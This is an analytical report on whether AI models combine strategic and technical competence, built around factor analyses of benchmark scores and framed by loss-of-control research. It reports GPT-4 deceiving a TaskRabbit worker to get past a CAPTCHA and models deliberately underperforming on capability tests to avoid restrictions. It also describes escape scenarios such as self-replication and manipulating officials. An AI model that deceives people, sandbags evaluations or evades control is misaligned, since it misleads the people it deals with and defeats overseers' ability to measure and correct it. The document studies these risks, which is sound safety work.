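# Do general-purpose AI models have strategic and technical competence together? How to test it and what the evidence shows

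## What strategic and technical competence are, and what counts as having both

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text, images and other data, and can carry out many kinds of task. A single model can draft a contract, repair a piece of software, explain a chemical reaction and play one side of a salary negotiation. The most familiar are large language models, which work mainly with text and are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

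Technical competence is knowledge and skill in mathematics, programming, engineering and the natural sciences. Strategic competence is knowledge of people, institutions and the model's own situation, and skill in using it to plan around what others will do. People can easily have either one without the other. Some fine engineers, for example, cannot run a meeting. Evidence is needed to determine whether the same is true of AI models.

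### Why the combination matters

Interest in the pair comes from research on loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, uses that term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and some consider it implausible. The report lists abilities that would be relevant, including deception, persuasion, long-range planning and autonomous replication (making working copies of itself). It adds that a system would have to combine several of them over long periods in real-world settings. The work would be partly technical, such as installing a copy on a new server, and partly strategic, such as anticipating what the server's owners will do when they notice.

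If an AI system needs both competences to cause a catastrophe on its own, then how often one system has both matters a great deal. Research on the risk has mostly examined the contributing factors one at a time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the evidence for each of eight properties that threat models treat as necessary for loss of control. It lists as a limitation that it does not model how the properties contribute jointly.

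The premise that both are necessary for a catastrophe is open to dispute. Knight Lee (2024), in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks) might excel at engineering and be poor at strategy. The post offers only limited reassurance, because a system that could build self-replicating machines might need no more strategic skill than a chatbot has, and a poor strategist could still build a successor that was a good one. This argument lowers the level of strategic competence that a catastrophe would require, but not to zero, so it still matters whether a model has both kinds of competence together.

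### What belongs to each competence

Technical tasks include proving a theorem, finding the fault in a program and choosing the steps of a chemical synthesis. Whether an answer is right depends on logic or nature, not on anyone's opinion. Strategic tasks involve other people. For example, a negotiator judges whether a supplier's deadline is a bluff, and an official who wants a rule changed works out which committee can block it and speaks to its chair first.

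Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, is one of two narrower concepts that recur in tests of strategic competence. Suppose Anna moves Ben's keys while he is out. Someone who saw her do it can say where the keys are from memory alone, but needs theory of mind to predict that Ben will look in the old place.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives examples of what a highly situationally aware model could use: which behaviour its human supervisors are looking for, which algorithms and data they probably used to train it, and how other copies of it might be in use elsewhere. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a simple test in which the model is told to respond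 in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model that answers in German has applied a fact about itself. None of this implies consciousness, since the tests concern only what a model does.

Situational awareness is harder to measure than to define. A model may name its developer correctly only because the name appeared in its training data. Uuk and colleagues consider the problem of distinguishing self-knowledge from memorisation unresolved. Based on studies of systems available up to mid-2025, they judged situational awareness "weakly implausible", though the verdict depended on how strict the scoring was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on tests by developers and outside evaluators, concluded that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. This ability is more relevant to strategic competence, because noticing an unannounced test requires a model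 to apply what it has learned, whereas it may simply be repeating its developer's name from memory.

A model with good theory of mind and situational awareness may still be a poor strategist, because it also has to turn what it infers into a plan and revise the plan when people react.

### Borderline cases

Planning can be technical or strategic. A schedule for building a bridge is a technical plan, while a plan for getting a hostile council to approve the bridge is a strategic one. A workable rule is that a plan is strategic if its success depends on anticipating how people or institutions will respond. The rule specifies people or institutions because a chess program can anticipate an opponent's moves with great skill without any knowledge of people.

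Programming requires both kinds of competence when it involves colleagues. Fixing a well-described bug is technical, but working out what someone wanted when they filed a vague complaint, or which team will object to a change, draws on strategic competence. A test that checks only whether the finished code runs therefore measures mainly the technical part of a programmer's job. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that the two can never be perfectly separated. A transit system serves human passengers, so the problem of designing one contains information about them, and even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who set them.

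Hacking is the hardest case to classify because an attacker may either exploit a flaw in the code or phone an employee and talk them into revealing a password, which security specialists call social engineering. Kumar and Garrabrant observed that breaking into supposedly secure systems is much easier with a good psychological model of the people who run them. A small example comes from tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Grey and Segerie recount that it got help from a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit by claiming to have a vision impairment.

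In that episode, the system used deception to make up for a technical skill it lacked. A single score for "hacking" can hide this substitution, so a test that mixes the two competences is weak evidence about either one unless the evaluators report its parts separately. The episode also complicates the argument about catastrophe, because a system that is strong in one competence may sometimes make up for weakness in the other.

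### Competence is not disposition

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes an AI system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Loss of control would require both, according to *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a third factor, a setting that gives the system access and opportunity. Saying that a model has both strategic and technical competence describes only its capabilities, so a model could have both at a high level and still be quite safe.

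Capability and propensity are hard to separate in testing, because evaluators see only behaviour. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It distinguishes having a capability from showing it on a given occasion, so a system may fail for reasons other than lacking the capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in results. The propensities it examined included risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge.

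A model may also underperform deliberately, which is a harder case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which some models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A model that does this has used information about its own situation, so its low technical score is a sign of strategic competence. Anyone who took the score at face value would misjudge both competences.

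### How one training process might teach both

Developers make a general-purpose model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a broad body of text, often together with images or audio. It processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical weights in response to its errors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the procedure rewards those that a person or a program judges good.

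Pretraining gives the best reason to expect both competences in one model. The training text includes physics textbooks, which are easier to predict for a model that has learned some physics. It also includes quarrels, diplomatic cables and office emails, and a model can predict these more easily if it has learned what the writers want and what they believe about each other. A good deal of the text is about AI. Ngo and colleagues noted that models trained on internet text can describe at length how neural networks work and what people use them for, which is knowledge a model could use to develop situational awareness. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained on human text and video to be much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in a computer-generated virtual world.

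The later stages of training could favor either kind of competence. A model rewarded by human raters gains from learning what people like to hear, while a model whose answers are checked by a program, as in mathematics and coding, is rewarded for technical skill. Knight Lee's case for lopsided systems rests on this difference. An engineering design can be tested soon, but the quality of a long-term strategy may show only after years, and developers cannot easily reward what they cannot evaluate. Seth Herd replied in a comment on the post that people learn strategy largely from accounts of other people's successes and failures, and that an AI could do the same. Pretraining text contains many such accounts. Knight Lee answered that they are a biased sample and that learning from them levels off.

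Commercial incentives could favor either narrow or broad competence. *The bullseye framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that "idiot savant" AIs are likely because developers fix flaws in the field a system is meant for and leave flaws in other fields. One response was that developers may well train a single system to plan strategically, get people to do things and control physical equipment, since all of these are useful. These are all predictions from how training works, and only measurements on actual models can show which effect is larger.

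### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Models have both competences" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one may be worth little for another.

Co-presence means that one system has both competences above a stated level. To establish it for a particular model, evaluators need a sound test and a threshold for each competence, but they don't need to compare the model with others. To claim that co-presence is the default, they must also show that it holds for most systems in a defined group.

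Correlation across models means that models which score higher on one kind of test tend to score higher on the other. Measuring it requires scores from many models. Even when the correlation is strong, every model could fall below the threshold on both tests, because correlation measures how the models compare with each other, not how high they score. It also does not show why the scores rise together. Researchers can look for a shared factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the difference between models, but that factor may only reflect newer and larger models being better at everything.

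Inseparability is the stronger claim that training cannot produce one competence without the other. Even a strong correlation between existing models' scores on the two cannot establish this, because most of those models learned from similar text, which could have taught them both. Evidence has to come from attempts to train one competence without the other. These include specialists, which are general models trained further on one field, and domain-only systems, which learn from one kind of data from the start. A single system with high and broad technical competence and very little strategic competence would refute the claim. A narrow system, such as one that only predicts the shapes of proteins, refutes it for that narrow skill but leaves open whether broad technical competence can exist without strategic competence.

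Writers on AI risk do not always need the strongest version of the claim that strategic and technical competence occur together. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger defines "STEM-level AGI" as a system with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans do, and expects such systems to be good at other tasks too. His expectation that these abilities will occur together could be correct even if a determined developer could build an exception.

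### The arithmetic of two thresholds

How much correlation affects the number of systems with both competences depends on how many pass each test. Suppose 30% pass the technical threshold and 30% pass the strategic one. If the results are independent, meaning that passing one test gives no information about passing the other, 9% of systems pass both (0.30 × 0.30). If exactly the same systems pass each test, 30% pass both, more than three times as many.

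Now suppose that 95% of systems pass each test. If the results are independent, 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, or about 90%, pass both. If the same systems pass each test, 95% pass both. If no system fails both, 5% fail one test and a different 5% fail the other, which leaves 90%. Most systems therefore pass both tests even if the results are uncorrelated. In general, if shares *p* and *q* pass the two tests, the share that passes both is at least *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*.

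| Pass technical test | Pass strategic test | Both: least possible | Both: independent | Both: correlation of 0.5 | Both: most possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 9% | 16% | 30% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 95% | 30% | 25% | 28.5% | 30% | 30% |

The column for a correlation of 0.5 assumes that scores on the two tests follow a joint bell curve, and its figures are rounded. In the last row nearly every system is technically competent, so the share with both competences stays close to the share with strategic competence, about 30%, whatever the correlation.

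These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing which systems were counted and where the thresholds were set. The leading models in a given month will have higher pass rates than all downloadable models taken together. The right thresholds also depend on the danger being considered. Knight Lee's self-replicating machines would take extraordinary engineering and modest strategy, while a system that gained power by manipulating officials might need the reverse. A model could therefore count as having both competences for one scenario but not the other.

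## Finding the shared factor in a table of model scores

Correlation across models is easier to study than inseparability, because public leaderboards already list the scores of hundreds of models on dozens of tests. Several research groups have looked for a shared factor in these scores, using methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. Most found a large one. How much it reveals about strategic competence depends on the tests included, and nearly all of them measure technical skill, reading or general knowledge.

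### From scores to correlations

The analysis starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each test. The columns may use different scales, such as percentages in one and chess-style ratings in another. Researchers therefore standardise each column by subtracting its average from every score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average. If models average 60% on a coding test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that scores 80% has a standardised score of +2. Every column then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

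The next step is to compute the correlation between each pair of columns. This is the average product of the two standardised scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores on one test predict the scores on the other exactly, with both rising together. A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and a negative correlation means models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. Twelve tests produce 66 correlations, which is too many to interpret by eye.

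### Extracting components and factors

Principal component analysis summarises these correlations using weighted sums of the standardised scores, called principal components. The first component uses the weights that give the sum the largest possible variance, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. This variance is called the first eigenvalue. Under the same rule, each later component has the largest variance possible while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and its variance is the next eigenvalue. Because each standardised test has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to the number of tests.

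If four tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first component weights them equally. Each weight is ½, because the squared weights must add up to 1. The variance of the weighted sum is ¼ × (4 × 1 + 12 × 0.7) = 3.1, where 12 is the six pairs counted twice. The first component therefore holds 3.1 of the 4 units of variance, or 77.5%. The other three eigenvalues are 0.3 each.

For *K* tests that all correlate at *r*, the same reasoning gives a first eigenvalue of 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*. The first component can therefore explain a large share of the variance even when the correlations are weak. With four tests that correlate at only 0.3, it explains 47.5%, and with four unrelated tests it still explains 25%. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the first eigenvalue, because equal weights produce that value and other weights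 may produce a larger one.

Factor analysis instead treats each score as the sum of a part that depends on one or more underlying factors and a part unique to that test, which includes measurement error. A test's loading on a factor is the strength of the link between them. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so in the four-test case each loading is √0.7, or about 0.84. The factor accounts for 70% of the variance in each test, and the remaining 30% is unique to that test.

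The same four tests have now produced two percentages, 77.5% and 70%, and could produce a third, because the factor accounts for 100% of the variance that the tests share. Percentages from studies that used different methods are therefore not directly comparable. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) preferred factor analysis in *From Benchmarks to Skills* because principal components mix shared and unique variation, so one erratic test can dominate a component. Principal components are, however, simple to compute and useful for prediction.

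### Deciding how many factors to keep

A table with twelve tests has twelve eigenvalues, and most of them reflect noise. Parallel analysis identifies the ones that don't. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real one, and computes their eigenvalues. Some of these will be well above 1, because in a limited sample even random columns correlate a little by chance. A factor in the real table counts only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in, say, 95% of the random tables.

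*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied parallel analysis to the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve tests, where a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the random-data threshold of 1.79. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the analysis kept one factor. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance (9.53 ÷ 12).

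Researchers commonly use other rules to choose the number of factors. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should account for more variance than a single test. In the scree method, researchers plot the eigenvalues in descending order and look for the bend where the curve flattens. Some researchers add factors until the factors explain a chosen share of the variance. The Hull method selects the solution with the best trade-off between fit and simplicity.

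### Early results, 2023 and 2024

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) ran what they believed was the first such study of language models. They analysed the scores of 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023, including versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method indicated three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, meaning the ability to predict text (31%), and reasoning (17%).

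The study's abstract concludes that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". That is a fair reading of the factors, but the data also contain a large shared component. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tests implies a first principal component with at least 58% of the variance. The three factors also overlapped, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. With almost as many tasks as models, the fit was poor, but a second analysis using a method better suited to small samples found much the same three groups.

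In the study, models given extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). This training may have improved one ability while damaging the other, although neither is strategic competence.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models whose scores were listed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, then removed close duplicates, which would have inflated the apparent sample size. This left 591 models with scores on twelve tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the average was 0.73, compared with a typical 0.45 to 0.50 for human cognitive tests.

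Parallel analysis indicated one factor, but a model with only one factor fitted the data badly, scoring 0.814 on an index where researchers usually look for at least 0.95. Ilić and Gignac therefore added a smaller factor for reading and specialised knowledge, and allowed a few very similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. This version fitted well, and its general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in human samples. The test most closely tied to the general factor was a set of mathematics questions.

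They suggested that the correlations were higher than in humans partly because language models do not get tired or distracted and many of the tests had hundreds of questions, so the scores contained little random error to weaken the correlations. The tests were also more alike than those in a full human battery, which would include spatial puzzles. Across only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still above the human figure.

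In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) aimed to predict model performance. They applied principal component analysis to the scores on eight tests of 77 models that had only been pretrained. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was close to a general average, the second gave extra weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Programming probably stood out partly because the sample included models trained specially on code, such as StarCoder.

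Ruan and colleagues also used these components to predict scores on tests outside the set that produced them. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. They warned that this type of analysis depends heavily on the models and tests chosen.

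### A single factor across 156 models

All the models in those studies are now several generations old. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a similar analysis on scores for 156 newer models from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on many developers' models. They chose ten widely used tests and a form of factor analysis that considers only the variance the tests share. Parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance.

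The published loadings are consistent with that figure. They range from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, and the squares of the ten loadings average 0.75.

Of the tests in this group, τ-Bench involves other people most directly. The model acts as a customer-service agent, talks to a simulated customer and has to follow a company's rules. τ-Bench has a loading of 0.818 on the shared factor. If that factor fully explained the correlations, τ-Bench would correlate with GPQA Diamond at about 0.77, the product of their loadings (0.818 × 0.943). The factor leaves a third of the variation in τ-Bench scores unexplained. Some of that will be measurement error, and some may come from a skill that the other tests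 don't require.

Haznitrama and colleagues saw the strong factor as a limitation of current testing, since it suggests that many popular tests measure the same thing. They adapted three tests that psychologists use to assess specific mental functions and gave them to ten models. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard tests. But scores on one version, which presented visual pattern puzzles as images, correlated with the standard average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but the contrast suggests that an ability can be largely unrelated to a factor that dominates the usual tests.

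### What a correlation of 0.68 means in practice

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared tests using rank correlations, without extracting any factors. Rank correlations use the order of the models' scores and ignore the distances between them. The median correlation between pairs of the 17 tests was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the tests into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

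Epoch's description of its methods gives those last two numbers in the opposite order and puts the number of tests at 15 instead of 17. The order in the overview is almost certainly right, because Epoch concludes that correlations are "nearly as high" between categories as within them, which implies that the figure between categories is the lower one.

A correlation can be turned into odds if the scores on both tests follow a joint bell curve. The chance that a model in the top half on one test is also in the top half on the other is then ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians. For *r* = 0.68 this is about 74%, where unrelated tests would give 50%. For *r* = 0.79 it is 79%. (Treating Epoch's rank correlation as an ordinary one makes a difference of about one percentage point.)

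The odds are lower at the top of the table, which matters more for questions about dangerous capabilities. With the same correlation of 0.68, a model in the top tenth on one test has about a 45% chance of being in the top tenth on the other, compared with 10% if the scores were unrelated.

These figures are somewhat uncertain because Epoch required only five models in common for each pair of tests, and with so few, a single model can change a rank correlation a lot. If two tests rank five models identically, the correlation is 1. If the top model falls to the bottom on one test and the other four stay in order, the correlation drops to 0. Epoch also notes that tests whose results span many years will tend to agree, because newer models usually beat much older ones at almost everything.

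The categories are a bigger limitation for the present question. Comparing them mostly means comparing mathematics with coding and with reasoning puzzles, so the result shows that different technical skills tend to go together. The 0.68 figure is not an estimate of the correlation between technical and strategic competence.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The agreement between tests is Epoch's justification for combining them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give every model a capability *C*, and every test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

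score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The scale needs a reference point, and the researchers used WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous sentence refers to, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%.

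The method's main advantage is that it works even when many scores are missing. Few old models have scores on new tests, and strong models are no longer given easy ones. The study had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, less than a fifth of a complete table. Ordinary factor analysis needs a much fuller table. Epoch AI now calculates the index from 41 tests and publishes separate versions for software engineering and mathematics.

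However, the index is not evidence that there is only one factor, because the method assumes a single capability and would give each model a number even if several unrelated abilities existed. A better check is how well that number reproduces the scores. For tests with more than 40 recorded scores, predictions from the index accounted for 81% of the variation on average, which is good but leaves room for specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a software engineering test and worse on a test of working out where photographs were taken, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the photograph test.

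Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe what models can do, and they cite a separate analysis of similar data in which Greg Burnham found a second component. The index is a useful summary of general progress, but finding out whether a particular model is good at both coding and negotiation would still require testing it on each.

### Why studies disagree about the number of factors

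Published counts range from one factor to eight. Maimon and colleagues found eight using 60 models and 44 tasks. They kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and also wanted the factors to account for 85% of the variance, a standard that can let in extra factors. In the four-test example, the single component accounts for 77.5% of the variance, so reaching 85% would mean keeping a second component that reflects only differences between individual tests. Maimon and colleagues describe their number as a compromise between statistical support and ease of interpretation, and do not claim it is uniquely correct.

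Zhu notes that the number of factors found depends as much on the rule for deciding how many to keep as on the data. Parallel analysis is stricter than most alternatives, but Ilić and Gignac cite research in which it gave the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single component accounted for 90% of the variance in the scores of 19 models on five tests. All five tested mathematics, coding, science or general academic knowledge. The calculation left out a sixth test, MMLU-Pro, which consists of hard questions from many academic subjects and correlated at only 0.04 with the coding test HumanEval. That low correlation may be a quirk of the few models that took both tests. Still, this pair fitted the idea of a single factor worst, and the 90% figure does not reflect it.

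The problem is worse when a table has only one test of an unusual ability. For example, a table might have eleven technical tests that all correlate with each other at 0.7, and one bargaining test that correlates with none of them. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 10 × 0.7 = 8, or 67% of the variance. The bargaining test forms its own component with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which is so small that parallel analysis would not retain it. A researcher would correctly report one dominant factor, but a careless reader would conclude that it included bargaining, even though the bargaining test's loading on it was zero.

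If a second bargaining test that correlates at 0.7 with the first replaces one of the technical tests, the two bargaining tests produce an eigenvalue of 1.7. That would exceed the threshold of 1.57 that Zhu obtained from random tables of this width, so the table would have two factors instead of one, even though the models and their abilities are the same. An ability generally needs at least two tests, and preferably more, to appear as a factor. When only one test measures an ability, that test's loading is more informative than the number of factors.

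### Which competence the tests measure

The tests behind the main results fall into three rough groups. Some tests could fit more than one group, since a reading passage may be about science and a general knowledge test usually covers a mix of subjects.

| Study | Mathematics, coding, science and formal reasoning | Language, reading and general knowledge | Closest to strategic competence |
|---|---|---|---|
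| Burnell and colleagues, 27 tasks | GSM8K, MATH, two synthetic reasoning tasks, Dyck, bAbI | MMLU, NaturalQuestions, OpenbookQA, XSUM, WikiFact, QuAC, BoolQ, RAFT, NarrativeQA, CNN/DailyMail, IMDB, ICE, The Pile, TwitterAAE, BLiMP, TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, LegalSupport, LSAT | BBQ (social stereotypes), CivilComments (abusive comments) |
| Ilić and Gignac, 12 tests | GSM8K, four sets of mathematics questions, health sciences | HellaSwag, WinoGrande, European history, US history, miscellaneous knowledge | Questions on international law, business ethics and philosophy |
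| Ruan and colleagues, 8 tests | GSM8K, HumanEval | MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, XWinograd, TruthfulQA | None |
| Haznitrama and colleagues, 10 tests | GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench, SciCode, AIME 2025, Terminal-Bench | MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR, IFBench | τ-Bench (customer service) |

The last column has four entries out of 57, and none of them is a good test of strategic competence. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. CivilComments tests whether a model can recognize toxic comments. A model can answer multiple-choice questions about international law without being able to predict what a government will do next. τ-Bench comes closest because the model has to deal with a customer over several turns, but the customer is rarely trying to outwit it. No test in the table measures situational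 awareness, persuasion or bargaining against an opponent.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a longer and more varied list of tests, including research mathematics, hacking challenges, computer-aided design, video questions and creative writing. The most relevant is probably The Agent Company, which places a model in a simulated software firm where some tasks involve getting information from colleagues. It is one of 38 tests, and its single score for completing office tasks mixes strategic and technical competence.

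Scores on the few socially relevant tests correlate with scores on the technical ones. Across the 29 models in the study by Burnell and colleagues, scores on CivilComments correlated at 0.89 with scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on questions about law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.84 with scores on questions about statistics, algebra and econometrics. This is some evidence that knowledge about people and institutions grows with technical knowledge. It is weak evidence about strategy, because classifying a comment or recalling a legal principle requires no plan, and nobody reacts to the answer.

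Among their eight factors, Maimon and colleagues identified one named "Social & ethical judgment", separate from the factor for graduate-level reasoning. Their wider choice of tasks may have revealed a social ability that shorter lists had hidden. But the separation cannot show how closely social and technical ability are related, because their method assumes the factors are uncorrelated. The name came from language models asked to summarise the tasks with the highest loadings, and the factor rested on fewer tasks than the broadest factors. Ethical judgment is also fairly different from strategy.

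## Separating the shared factor from release date and model size

Differences in model age and size explain part of the large shared factor. Score tables mix old and new, small and large models, and newer and larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on two tests rise together even if the skills behind them are unrelated. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren in the same way, because both increase with age.

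A benchmark can include models released many years apart. Epoch AI's results for METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking of models can more easily differ from the rankings on other tests.

### Working out a partial correlation

A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two scores after removing the part of each that a third variable predicts. If two tests correlate with each other at *r*, and with release date at *a* and *b*, it is

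partial correlation = (*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

The product *ab* is the correlation that release date alone would produce. The denominator rescales the result because each score varies less once the effect of date is removed.

The twelve tests that Zhu analysed have an average correlation of 0.79. Suppose two tests have this correlation and release date explains half the variance in each. Then *a* and *b* are both √0.5, or about 0.71, and their product is 0.5. The denominator is also 0.5, so the partial correlation is (0.79 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.58.

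Under the same assumption, two skills with nothing in common except their improvement over time would correlate at 0.5, and the adjustment would reduce this to zero. The adjustment reduces weaker correlations by a larger proportion. Epoch AI's median correlation of 0.68 between tests in different categories would fall to 0.36.

Adjusting for release date lowers the correlation from 0.79 to 0.58. A model in the top half on one test then has about a 70% chance of being in the top half on the other, down from 79%. After the adjustment, "top half" means doing well for a model of that release date.

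### Removing release date from a 2026 leaderboard

Zhu applied this kind of adjustment to Artificial Analysis scores collected on 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 548 model configurations, of which 421 had enough scores to keep. Only 96 had scores on all twelve tests, and the main results are based on those.

Four of the tests imitate paid work. GDPval compares the quality of work on professional tasks, Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests work at a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking have the model help a simulated customer. The other eight cover science, coding, general knowledge, long documents and following instructions. The analysis therefore mostly measures technical competence, and only the two customer tests involve dealing with someone else.

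Zhu used a three-factor solution to measure how dominant the first factor was, because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date explained 50.5% of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

To adjust for date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each test's scores against release date. The factor analysis then used the residuals, the differences between each model's actual scores and the scores predicted from its release date. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

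The size of that drop is very uncertain. Zhu bootstrapped it, drawing many new samples from the 96 configurations and repeating the calculation on each, and got a 95% interval of −5.3 to +32.7 points. The data are therefore consistent with no drop at all and with a drop of nearly half the original share. Before the analysis, Zhu had set 15 points as the threshold for a substantial drop, and reported that the 14.9-point drop did not meet it.

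Other ways of choosing the sample gave larger drops. Keeping one row per model instead of one per reasoning setting left 89 rows, and the first factor's share fell by 24.1 points after adjustment, from 90.2% to 66.1%. Among 58 configurations with known training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), adjusting for date lowered the share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu suggests this is probably because later models are also larger, so date and compute split the variation they share.

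After the adjustment for release date, parallel analysis still kept one factor, so release date explains only part of why the same models do well across these tests.

### Do several factors predict better than one?

A table of scores can reflect smaller abilities that are too weak to pass parallel analysis but still help with prediction. Zhu looked for them by hiding one of the four work-related tests at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. One set of predictions used a model's average score on the eleven tests, and another used three factors.

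With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages extreme weights, the average score explained 77.1% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. Compared with the average score, the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 in standardised units (interval 0.019 to 0.055). Release date and model size alone explained only about 46% of the variation, so the other test scores contained a lot of information beyond those two variables.

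With methods based on decision trees, which make predictions by repeatedly splitting the models into groups, three factors predicted less accurately than the average score. Using the three factors increased the error by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree methods predicted less accurately even from the average score, and 96 configurations is a small sample for them. But the advantage of three factors in the linear result is small and depends on the method, so it is only modest evidence for several abilities.

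It is also weak evidence that paid work requires a special ability. Under ridge regression, three factors improved predictions for the other eight tests slightly more, by an average of 0.048. Zhu also hid only one work-related test at a time, so the other three work-related tests could help predict it.

### Removing model size

Developers often keep the sizes of their leading models secret, so studies of size rely on models that anyone can download. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 of these, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (numerical weights). The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. In one task, the model must keep track of objects as they change hands, and in another it must recognise sarcasm. Recognising sarcasm requires some social understanding,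 but none of the 19 tasks requires a plan that anticipates how people will react.

For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from its size, starting at the score expected from random guessing. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation, depending on the task. Kearns then subtracted these predictions from the scores and correlated the remainders between tasks. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. The partial correlation formula gives the same fall if size explains about 31% of the variation in each score, which is well within the range of the fitted curves.

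Kearns draws a stronger conclusion from another result, arguing that model size created the illusion of a general factor in earlier studies. The first factor accounted for 72% of the common variance in an ordinary factor analysis, but 41% in Kearns's preferred model, which includes size.

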